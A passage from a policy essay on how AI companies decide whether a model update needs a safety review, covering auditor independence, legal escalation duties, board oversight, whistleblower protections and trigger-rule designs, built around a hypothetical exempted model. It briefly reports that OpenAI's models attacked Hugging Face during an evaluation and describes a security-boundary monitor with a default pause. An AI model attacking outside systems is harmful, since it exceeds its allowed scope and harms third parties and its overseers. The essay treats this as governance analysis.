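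Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for lenient auditors. They also want the industry to find ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies being audited, such as having insurers pay or using a fund run by a regulator. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence beyond a few studies on how well they work. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI companies and would benefit if audits became standard, though their caution about payment doesn't obviously serve that interest.

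Two other papers treat measurements as something companies will try to influence. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models companies that can shape the tests used to judge them. Their incentive to do so grows with the consequences of the score and with how easily outsiders can influence the test. A benchmark that determines whether a five-week review takes place would be an obvious target. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates evaluators who depend on developers for revenue, but its results are too weak to base a policy on. When simple rules controlled the simulated companies, the market became slightly more concentrated, though the change could easily have been chance. When language models controlled them, it became less concentrated, but the researchers ran that version only twice.

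Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading scheme is more directly useful for judging in-house counsel, although they designed it for audits of AI agents. They grade an auditor's independence from 0, for someone reviewing their own work, to 3, for someone appointed and paid by an outside party. A second team in the same reporting line gets a 1, and so would a company lawyer who checks a product team's exemption. They grade the evidence separately, by who could have altered it, and the audit's overall grade is the lowest of its separate grades. If the lawyer sees only the product team's description of Heron Lite, the evidence gets a 0, and so does the ruling. Replacing the lawyer with an independent one wouldn't raise the ruling's grade, but giving the lawyer test results that the product team couldn't alter would raise it to 1.

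Brundage and colleagues don't consider even a company's internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance by themselves. They note that other professions start to worry about an auditor's independence when one client supplies 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. A salaried lawyer is far above that threshold because all of the lawyer's pay comes from one client, the employer.

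## Duties to escalate, and how well they have worked

Suppose an engineer on the Heron Lite project asks in a launch meeting when the safety review will start, and the product manager answers, "Legal says no review is needed." The engineer has seen the programming scores and doubts that this is right. In general, American law doesn't oblige the engineer to do anything. It gives lawyers, auditors, officers and directors duties to report problems upwards. For ordinary staff, it mostly limits how an employer may punish them if they choose to speak. The engineer's doubt will therefore lead to a review only if it reaches someone whose duty covers the case, or someone willing to act without a duty.

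### What the lawyers must do

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 307 required the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent companies before it. According to the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), these standards had to include a duty to report evidence of a material violation. The resulting rules are known as Part 205.

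A lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a violation reports it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer looks into it, gets the company to respond if there is a violation, and tells the lawyer the outcome. If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, they must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the whole board. The lawyer can go straight to the directors if reporting to the executives would be futile. A junior lawyer only has to tell their supervisor.

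Part 205 would probably not help with Heron Lite. It covers only lawyers who do SEC work, such as advising on filings, for companies whose shares are registered with the SEC or that have filed to sell shares to the public. A lawyer who only advises on product launches may not be covered. The rule is also limited to violations of securities law, of a fiduciary duty (the duty of directors and officers to act loyally and carefully for the company), or of a "similar" law. A danger that breaks no law doesn't count unless the company has misled investors about it, for example by telling them that every new model goes through a review.

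The standard of evidence is a bigger obstacle. The duty starts only when it would be unreasonable for a competent lawyer *not* to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. Competent lawyers can disagree about whether Heron Lite is "substantially modified", so a lawyer who takes the convenient view that it isn't has no duty to report. The engineer can make a report more likely by sending the lawyer the programming scores in writing, because a lawyer who has read them can't later claim to have relied on the product team's description.

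In 2002 the SEC proposed a tougher last step, "noisy withdrawal". An outside lawyer whose client ignored the warning would have had to resign, tell the SEC that the resignation was for professional reasons, and disown any affected filing. In-house lawyers could have kept their jobs but would also have had to disown the filing. Lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them, which would make them less able to prevent violations. The SEC never adopted the proposal. Instead, Part 205 permits a lawyer to go to the SEC to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial *financial* injury to the company or its investors. An outside lawyer can still resign without telling the SEC, and the company can hire another who is less likely to object.

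According to FindLaw's *Sanctions and discipline*, the SEC can censure lawyers who break the rules or bar them from practising before it, and lawyers who comply in good faith can't be disciplined under inconsistent state standards. Private parties can't sue under Part 205. The SEC has hardly used its power, and Allison Herren Lee, then a commissioner, complained about this in a 2022 speech, almost twenty years after the rules took effect. Lawyers may still be following the duty, because a warning that works inside a company leaves no public trace. But with so few cases, a lawyer deciding whether to upset the chief executive has little reason to fear the SEC.

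Being fired is a more realistic fear. In 2013, Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, told the company's audit committee that he suspected bribery in China. Bio-Rad fired him a few months later. The company said it fired him for his conduct at work, and outside lawyers had found no evidence for his suspicions. A jury still awarded him nearly $8 million in damages in 2017. An appeals court later set aside part of the verdict but upheld his claim under California law.

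State ethics rules apply more widely. Most follow the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13, which covers lawyers for any organisation, including private AI companies. It applies when a lawyer *knows* that somebody is breaching a legal obligation to the company, or breaking the law in a way that could be attributed to it, and substantial injury to the company is likely. The lawyer must then normally take the matter to a higher authority, if necessary the board. If the board won't deal with a clear violation of law, the model rule allows the lawyer to disclose it outside the company to protect the company from substantial injury. California's version also requires lawyers to take the matter to a higher authority, but doesn't allow them to disclose it outside the company.

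Both versions protect the company, so harm a model might do to other people counts only if it would also injure the company. A separate rule, Model Rule 1.6, lets a lawyer reveal confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, even if nobody is breaking the law. California allows this only if a crime would cause the death or injury. Neither confidentiality rule would help much with Heron Lite, because a lawyer could rarely call a death from an untested model "reasonably certain".

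The general counsel may have a simpler reason to act if the product manager has misquoted the legal department. Mira Murati's check with Jason Kwon worked because she asked the person who had supposedly given the advice. No rule required her to ask, and Kwon could not have corrected the statement without hearing about it.

### Whether privilege hides the ruling

The engineer may ask to see the legal advice and be told that it is privileged. Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, made to obtain legal advice, from courts, regulators and opponents. The privilege belongs to the company, and it doesn't prevent the lawyer from showing the advice to an employee who needs it. The refusal may be sincere, because sharing advice too widely can forfeit the privilege and legal departments restrict circulation for that reason. But the manager could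 name the lawyer, and the engineer could then ask whether the lawyer had seen the scores.

Privilege is a more serious barrier for people outside the company. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege covers what employees tell company lawyers but not the underlying facts. A state investigator could therefore establish that Heron Lite skipped its review, who launched it and how it scored, but not what the lawyer was asked or why the lawyer agreed. Investigators at Enron discovered the narrow questions from details of that kind, which they had only because the company had collapsed.

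A company can't always keep the advice secret. Privilege covers legal advice, but a trigger ruling is often partly a technical or business judgement. Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ask which purpose was primary. A company that defends itself by saying its lawyers approved the launch usually has to disclose what they wrote. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that advice from in-house lawyers isn't privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. If the courts applied that approach to the AI Act, the AI Office could read an in-house ruling that privilege would protect from California's attorney general.

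Privilege also puts the engineer at risk, because California's general whistleblower law doesn't protect employees from discipline for breaching lawyer-client confidentiality or revealing trade secrets. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception, but it is new, and a court may have to decide how the two laws interact. The engineer would be safer reporting the facts about the model than forwarding the lawyer's email. Wadler had more freedom, because the judge let him use privileged material to prove that Bio-Rad had retaliated against him.

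### What an auditor must do

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets deadlines for reporting illegal acts that auditors find at public companies. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must work out whether it probably happened, tell management, and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly trivial. The auditor must go to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, management hasn't dealt with it, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard report. The board then has one business day to tell the SEC. If the auditor doesn't receive a copy of that notice in time, it must give the SEC its own report within another business day, even if it resigns.

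This is a good design, because the process continues even if the board doesn't respond. But Congress's auditors found that the SEC had received only about thirty of these reports in roughly the first seven years. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that auditors had exposed about 10 percent of them and employees 17 percent.

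Heron Lite's exemption would almost certainly never reach the SEC this way. An auditor checking revenue and costs has no reason to learn how a model was classified. Even if the exemption broke SB 53, the maximum penalty of $1 million would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer earning $2 billion a year, far too little to materially affect the accounts. If the exemption was dangerous but legal, section 10A wouldn't apply.

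### What directors and officers must have in place

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have the most developed law on directors' duties to oversee a company. That law began with the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, so most of these claims fail.

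*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee their company. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings for years, and the company had food safety procedures and regular inspections. But the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and complying with regulations at the factory did not replace oversight by the board.

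In 2021 a lower court applied the same reasoning to Boeing after the two 737 MAX crashes. No board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, the board didn't discuss it regularly, and managers decided what to report. The judge let the claims against the directors proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. For a risk of this kind, a board needs a committee or a regular place on its agenda, a fixed schedule, a rule that managers must report safety problems to it, and minutes showing that it discussed them.

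The case over GM's ignition switch suggests that this would not bring the Heron Lite exemption to the board. A Delaware judge dismissed the shareholders' claims in 2015 because GM's board did have a system for reporting risks, even though news of the defect hadn't reached the board through it. Engineers had classified the defect as an inconvenience, so there was little to report. A board could likewise receive excellent reports on every reviewed model, hear nothing about the exempted ones, and still meet Delaware's requirements.

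Officers have similar duties, as the *McDonald's* decision confirmed in January 2023. Shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment, and of committing it himself. The judge held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information in their own area and report serious warning signs upwards. The suit failed a few weeks later on other grounds. The principle matters for AI companies because a head of safety or a general counsel is much closer to a trigger ruling than a director is. If the engineer sends the scores to the head of safety, that officer can't simply treat the matter as the lawyers' business, but an officer who sincerely accepts the exemption isn't acting in bad faith.

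Delaware's courts have been reluctant to extend these duties to risks that don't involve breaking the law. In 2022 a judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to enter government networks. He accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors let the company break the law or otherwise acted in bad faith. SB 53 may make it easier to sue an AI company's board, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework now also breaks the law. But such suits normally come after the harm, and any damages go to the company rather than to the people the model injured.

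A reporting system also depends on the honesty of the people who provide its information. Former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley testified that the board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

### OpenAI's committee and its counterparts

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit board, which Zico Kolter chairs, has unusually strong powers on paper. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its original non-profit kept control of a new for-profit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions. One condition, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is that the committee must have "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release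 even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

If a lawyer has ruled that Heron Lite is exempt because it is below every threshold, a committee with that last power could stop the launch without showing that the lawyer was wrong. The corporation's directors must also disregard shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security issues. In law, if not always in practice, this removes the main reason for a convenient ruling.

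But the committee needs to know about the launch. Kolter can attend all meetings of the corporation's board and receives everything it regularly receives, along with any other information it gets about AI safety and security. If the board never learns of an exemption, the memorandum doesn't ensure that he does. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI also hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security". A product manager could in effect decide not to trigger a review by judging that an update to an approved model isn't a safety matter and doesn't need the committee's approval.

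Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. It would be useful to know which models these were, and whether the committee has ever required a review of one that management considered exempt.

The Not For Private Gain coalition found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff to support its part-time members. The coalition also quotes OpenAI's account of the weeks before its models attacked Hugging Face. On June 27, 2026, staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is unknown whether anyone told the committee. The coalition includes Encode, one of the groups that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI could fill the gaps the coalition identifies by publishing the relevant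 documents.

The committee's independence has improved slightly. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required that, within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors, including Kolter, not sit on the corporation's board. Kolter was the only such director until September 2026, when OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the non-profit's eleven directors still sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website.

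Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors, but Anthropic's safety policy gives it a direct say over models only in some situations, such as when a risk report relies heavily on marginal risk. Under Google's framework, models that reach alert thresholds go to internal councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. These councils draw on the company's managers and researchers, who understand the models but aren't independent of the business. They would also be unlikely to hear of Heron Lite, because a model nobody has tested can't reach an alert threshold.

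### What the engineer may report, and to whom

California's SB 53 offers the engineer two kinds of protection. The first covers reports that the company has broken the law, which includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. All employees have this protection if they have reasonable cause for their belief, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The engineer doesn't have to be right, but the legal team's view that no review is needed may make reasonable cause harder to show, because the company will ask why an engineer thought they understood the rule better than its lawyers. A written comparison of the framework's wording with the test scores would help the engineer show reasonable cause.

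The second protection covers a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. It applies only to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who made Heron Lite cheaper to run may not qualify. A court may have to decide whether the term includes anyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team. Early drafts covered more people, including contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*.

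The law also covers only certain types of danger. Harm above its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion counts only if the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Suppose the engineer fears that criminals will use Heron Lite to attack hospitals. That danger wouldn't count, however many people might die, because a human would be directing the attacks.

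A protected report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to the statute as FindLaw publishes it, the company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except those whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

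Heron Lite launches in nine days, so the first monthly update could arrive three weeks too late, and the directors might hear about it two months after that. If the engineer complains about the exemption without accusing anybody, the executive who approved it may be among those who read the report. Anonymity may not help much if only four people had seen the scores. The Institute for Law & AI identifies another flaw, which is that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but "reasonable cause" to be protected from retaliation. Someone could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and punished them.

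Protection elsewhere varies in who it covers and what they can report.

| Law | Who it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, reports of danger | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, if it is catastrophic and of a listed type |
| California's general law | All employees, but not contractors | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and some relatives and colleagues | Mostly not; it covers breaches of EU law |
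| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI company staff; contractors too in the version proposed for the defence bill | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |

The EU whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and staff can report directly to the authorities. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks, even if no law has been broken. But an engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract probably could not rely on European law to get their job back if fired for reporting.

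Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the American bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that the bill's standard is workable because federal law has used the same words for government employees for decades. That standard would fit Heron Lite much better than SB 53's does, since the engineer wouldn't need to predict fifty casualties or find a broken rule. A different federal bill, the Senate draft that Stan described, could leave staff worse off because it would displace state AI laws, possibly including SB 53's protections.

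Reporting a danger that breaks no law may achieve little, even if the person reporting it is fully protected. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and the Institute for Law & AI found no federal authority with established jurisdiction over these risks. Company policies can fill some of this gap, because an internal reviewer can act on a danger without finding a violation. Anthropic's policy lets staff report noncompliance anonymously, but an engineer who thinks an exemption was dangerous but within the rules has no noncompliance to report.

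### Whether people use these channels, and what happens to them

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined records from a large hotline provider and found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines and settlements. Reporting may have helped managers fix problems early, or staff at well-run companies may trust the hotline more and so use it more. AI companies generally don't publish the figures needed for the same comparison.

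Reporting a concern can damage an employee's career. Among the fraud cases that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, 82 percent of the employees whose names became public said that they had been fired, had resigned under pressure, or had seen their jobs change significantly. This figure overstates the risk of an ordinary internal report, because a concern that a manager quietly resolves never becomes a public fraud case. It better reflects the risk when internal reporting fails.

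AI companies have also used contracts to discourage criticism. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies not to retaliate against people who go public with risk-related information "after other processes have failed", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). About half the signatories were anonymous. SB 53 now bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures.

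The most recent dispute is over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that the company said he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, which an IT error had left open to her.

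OpenAI denied that it had fired the three employees for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI didn't publish its evidence, which may contain confidential material, so outsiders can't tell whether the firings were retaliation. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treat the firings as proof that voluntary self-policing fails, but they help AI whistleblowers speak out, so they aren't neutral.

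SB 53 might not protect Korbak even if his account is entirely accurate. The law protects reports to government authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR, a private non-profit. He could still have a claim if OpenAI had punished him for a report to a manager. An employee only has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the firing, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so a lawsuit for damages is a much bigger threat to the company.

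The three fired researchers warned OpenAI's safety leadership in a letter that the firings were discouraging colleagues from speaking freely, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They have an interest in saying so, but the firings can have this effect regardless of who is right about the dispute. An engineer who hears "legal says no review is needed" knows that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs, but can't see OpenAI's evidence for firing them.

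## Trigger rules that would resist a convenient ruling

When an engineer hears "legal says no review is needed", the model will launch unless somebody objects. A company could write its trigger rule so that an exemption takes effect only after a lawyer has signed it and given reasons, or so that the launch waits for the reviewers whatever the lawyer thinks. Other fields have tried most of the possible designs, and AI companies have tried parts of them. No design stops executives who are willing to break the rule and pay the penalty, as KPMG's were, but many wrong exemptions result from nothing more than loose wording and haste.

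### Review by default, with listed exceptions

A company could review every change that isn't on a written list of exceptions, instead of waiting for someone to decide that a change meets a condition for review. The list might include price changes, new text in the user interface, and bug fixes that don't change the model's weights. Heron Lite has new weights, so it would need a review even if everyone in the launch meeting sincerely considered it an update.

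Suppose 150 of the 200 changes that Heron's maker ships each year fit the list. The other 50 each get a day of automated testing, and five of those need the full five-week review. This would take 50 days of testing and 25 weeks of one team's time, while fully reviewing all 200 changes would occupy twenty teams all year. Without the quick test, the 50 unlisted changes would all need full reviews, which would occupy about five teams all year.

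Teams would put pressure on the list of exceptions instead. A product manager who can't argue that a model is essentially unchanged can still describe a retrained model as a bug fix, and teams that lose a week over a harmless change will ask for another exception. American universities have used a list like this for decades, so their experience is a useful guide.

### Who may declare a study exempt from ethics review

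Under US federal rules, an institutional review board (IRB), usually a committee at a university or hospital, must approve research on people before it starts. The rules exempt some low-risk categories, including many surveys and classroom studies, but they don't specify who decides that a study fits a category. The Office for Human Research Protections, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, recommends that researchers not decide this alone because they have a potential conflict of interest. It also advises institutions to name the people who decide, give them enough information to decide correctly, and record the exact category for later audits. The department keeps the final say over studies it conducts or supports.

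Universities have applied this advice differently. Purdue University documents the reasons for each exemption and doesn't let researchers decide entirely on their own. According to the University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes*, researchers there assess their own studies first and a separate office then checks their answer. The federal office also allows a researcher to answer yes-or-no questions, file the form and start work at once, as long as this leads to correct rulings.

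UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* lets researchers exempt their own studies in four categories, but not if the study targets children or prisoners, if it uses medical records, or if a team member has a financial interest they must disclose. The last exception would disqualify nearly everyone at an AI company that pays its staff in shares. A narrower version could bar anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date from signing an exemption.

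UC Irvine also returns a study to the researcher if it didn't need board review. That saves time on harmless surveys, but an AI company shouldn't copy it, because reviewers most need to hear from the person who isn't sure whether Heron Lite is exempt.

Several universities tested how accurately researchers rule on their own studies. Researchers answered an online questionnaire, or "wizard", and the organisers compared its results with the review boards' decisions. Temple University's *IRB Wizard* says the purpose was to free reviewers for studies with more potential to harm people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports that the wizard and the boards agreed on 81 percent of 264 studies, and that the questions took less than 15 minutes on average.

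The association's suggestion that agreement might have been as high as 94 percent is too generous. That figure rightly excludes at least 10 disagreements in which a university was stricter than the federal rules, but it also excludes up to 23 in which researchers had misunderstood the categories, which is the kind of error a trigger rule has to withstand. Excluding only the first group raises agreement to about 85 percent. Some of the remaining errors will have been harmless, since a researcher can also wrongly conclude that a review is due.

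Federal officials proposed a nationwide self-exemption tool but left it out of the final rule in 2017. One specialist, Stockdale, called the tool "a terrible idea" in Relias Media's *Common Rule Change Took Six Years to Complete*.

The University of Wisconsin-Madison had better results with a simpler question, whether a project was research or an effort to improve a hospital's own services. Answering these queries had taken up a full-time reviewer. *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017) describes how the university turned its guidance into a form that project leaders complete themselves. Submissions fell by 30 percent in the first year and another 30 percent in the second, about half in total. A few people wrongly certified research projects as exempt, but another office noticed and sent the projects back.

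That second office is worth copying. At Heron's maker, the team that puts models on the servers could refuse any model without a review number or an exemption number. The team would only need to check that the number existed, not judge the review or exemption itself.

A list of exceptions can also give a strange answer when applied correctly. *Consent and Internet-Enabled Human Genomics*, an editorial by a journal's editors, describes a study by the DNA testing company 23andMe that arrived without evidence of ethics review. The researchers then obtained a ruling from a commercial review company that their work was "not human subjects research", because they had not interacted with the participants and could not readily identify them. The editors wrote that this seemed "preposterous" on its face, but acknowledged that it followed federal guidance and common practice. The ruling also came after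 the work was done, when a ruling against the researchers would have been very inconvenient. An exemption for an AI model should therefore be dated before the launch.

### Meta's automated questionnaire

Meta has planned something like the wizard for its products. Until recently, human reviewers assessed almost all new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (May 2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would then verify that it had met them.

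Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle novel and complex ones. But according to the documents, it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), who campaign on these issues for the privacy group EPIC, called the move an example of putting profit before responsible development. The documents described a plan, so they can't show how often the system would be wrong.

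The product team supplies the description at the start and confirms its own compliance at the end, a weakness that a better AI system wouldn't remove. If Heron Lite's team writes "faster, cheaper version of an approved model", even an excellent system may classify the model as low-risk. The system would do better if it read the weights' history, the access settings and the test scores directly, and sent the case to a person whenever any of these was missing.

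### Triggers that nobody has to interpret

A mechanical trigger starts a review when a number or a setting changes. Any threshold will treat some similar cases differently because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, most risks vary continuously. The advantage is that nobody can dispute whether a condition such as a date has been met.

| Trigger | How it goes stale | How a developer can avoid it |
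|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Ever more models exceed a fixed number, while smaller models become dangerous | Distil a larger model, or let a small one reason for longer |
| Elapsed time | Releases speed up and more of them fall between reviews | Launch just after a review |
| Jump in a benchmark score | Models reach the top of the scale | Choose a favourable test or comparison |
| Change of access | New kinds of access appear that the list doesn't include | Widen access in many small steps |

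Compute thresholds have the best-documented problems. At the end of 2024, about 20 models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 would exceed it by the end of 2028, 81 of them above California's threshold of 10²⁶. Regulators may not be able to supervise that many, but raising the threshold would exempt models that are just as capable as before. Developers also report their own compute figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check on them in any of the three jurisdictions it examined.

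*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute developers can save and proposes corrections. Distillation and similar methods can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. If a developer spends 2 × 10²⁵ operations distilling a model, a regulator could therefore count up to 2 × 10²⁶, which is over California's threshold. The paper proposes counting fine-tuning once it uses 15 percent of the original training compute, because general performance improves measurably at about that level. Heron Code's fine-tuning used 20 percent, so it would count.

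The fine-tuning correction is the weaker one. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a model that improved markedly at mathematics after fine-tuning with less than 10 percent of its original compute. A developer could presumably add a narrow skill such as hacking with as little compute, so a company that wants to catch Heron Code's successors needs to test for that skill directly.

Computing power at the time of use is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more than the efficient amount of compute on each answer can usually replace about 99 percent of the training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might then perform like one trained with 10²⁶. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing and emerging compute rules and found that none attaches a duty to compute at the time of use. It still describes training compute as a useful first screen.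 A company could add its own trigger, such as requiring a new review whenever it raises the maximum compute per task tenfold. Google's updated Deep Think might have met such a trigger.

Elapsed time is the easiest trigger to apply, and Anthropic already uses it for public models. But major releases come roughly every 110 days, according to figures in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). One or two can therefore fall between six-monthly reviews, so elapsed time works better as a backstop than as the only trigger.

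A change of access is the most promising trigger for internal models, because computers already log who can use what. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts a public model as an internal-use case if staff get a version with more capability, wider access or weaker filters. It proposes a risk report whenever a developer internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, but someone must still interpret "substantially". *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) would partly avoid this problem by having developers report new uses on privileged tasks, even if they think an earlier safety case covers the risk. Giving a model permission to change production code or train a successor could trigger a review automatically, without anyone estimating the model's capability.

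A large company makes thousands of permission changes, so it would have to list the few that matter and revise the list regularly. Reviews are harder to avoid when there are several triggers and any one of them is enough. Heron Lite's team could keep compute low, but it couldn't also avoid a trigger for new weights and another for twenty thousand new users.

### Anyone can open a review, only the reviewers can close it

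Under this rule, any employee can ask for a review, and the company can't launch until the review body closes the case with a written reason. Executives and lawyers can argue for closing the case but can't close it themselves. The engineer who doubts Heron Lite's exemption no longer has to prove the lawyers wrong.

OpenAI has adopted a similar default for a different decision. Since August 2026, its monitoring system has paged the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary during research. Unless the teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The people responsible for a training run therefore can't keep it going just because nobody has proved that something is wrong. A launch decision would allow more time but could use the same default.

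Letting any employee open a review can cause unnecessary delay. An anxious employee could open reviews of everything, and a rival team could open one out of spite. Reviewers can handle most of these cases quickly if the rule lets them close an easy one within a day, with a one-sentence explanation. If they need a week to close a case about a bug fix, managers will discourage staff from opening reviews.

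Two other problems are harder to fix. Staff have to know that a launch is coming, so the company would need an internal list of planned launches and new internal uses. Opening a review also annoys powerful colleagues, which matters more since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whatever the reasons. Letting staff request reviews anonymously would help in larger teams.

The rule also fails if the executive controls the reviewers. At OpenAI, the leadership's power to decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would have to move to the board's safety committee, at least for closing a review.

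### Signed exemptions and direct confirmation

A company could treat an exemption as valid only once the person who granted it has signed a short statement and sent it to the review body. The statement would quote the rule, identify the earlier model used for comparison, list the facts and who supplied them, and explain the conclusion. For Heron Lite, it would have to include something like "we have run no cyber tests on this model, and its programming scores are higher than Heron's", and a lawyer asked to sign that may well ask for the tests first.

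Ethics boards already record the category and often the reasons, and the EU's AI Act will require a similar record for some systems once the postponed rules apply. At San Onofre, the regulator could not reconstruct a ruling because the operator had kept too little explanation of it. A statement might take an hour to write, which is little compared with a five-week review but too much for a price change. A price change could instead have a one-line entry citing the listed exception.

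People who must sign a written statement may fill it with boilerplate, and lawyers may advise them to write as little as possible because an opponent in court could obtain it. The company can reduce the second problem by keeping the facts on a separate page from the legal advice, since privilege doesn't protect the facts anyway. Boilerplate is harder to prevent, but a named person who signs a false description of a model has more to lose than someone who only agrees informally.

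A related rule would cover secondhand rulings. "Legal has cleared it" would count only after the lawyer had confirmed it directly to the person relying on it. Mira Murati checked with the lawyer on her own initiative. According to Gizmodo's summary of the *New Yorker*'s account, OpenAI's general counsel, Jason Kwon, told her he was "confused where sam got that impression". The quotation seems to come from Ilya Sutskever's memos, so Murati may be its only source. The reported reply makes it unlikely that Kwon had knowingly given the ruling, but Sam Altman could have misunderstood a narrower answer.

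Confirming the ruling with the lawyer takes minutes. The main obstacle is social, because checking on a chief executive suggests distrust. A launch form that automatically messages the named lawyer every time avoids this problem. However, confirmation only establishes that the lawyer gave the ruling, not whether the lawyer read the threshold too narrowly.

### Lawyers for the text, safety staff for the facts

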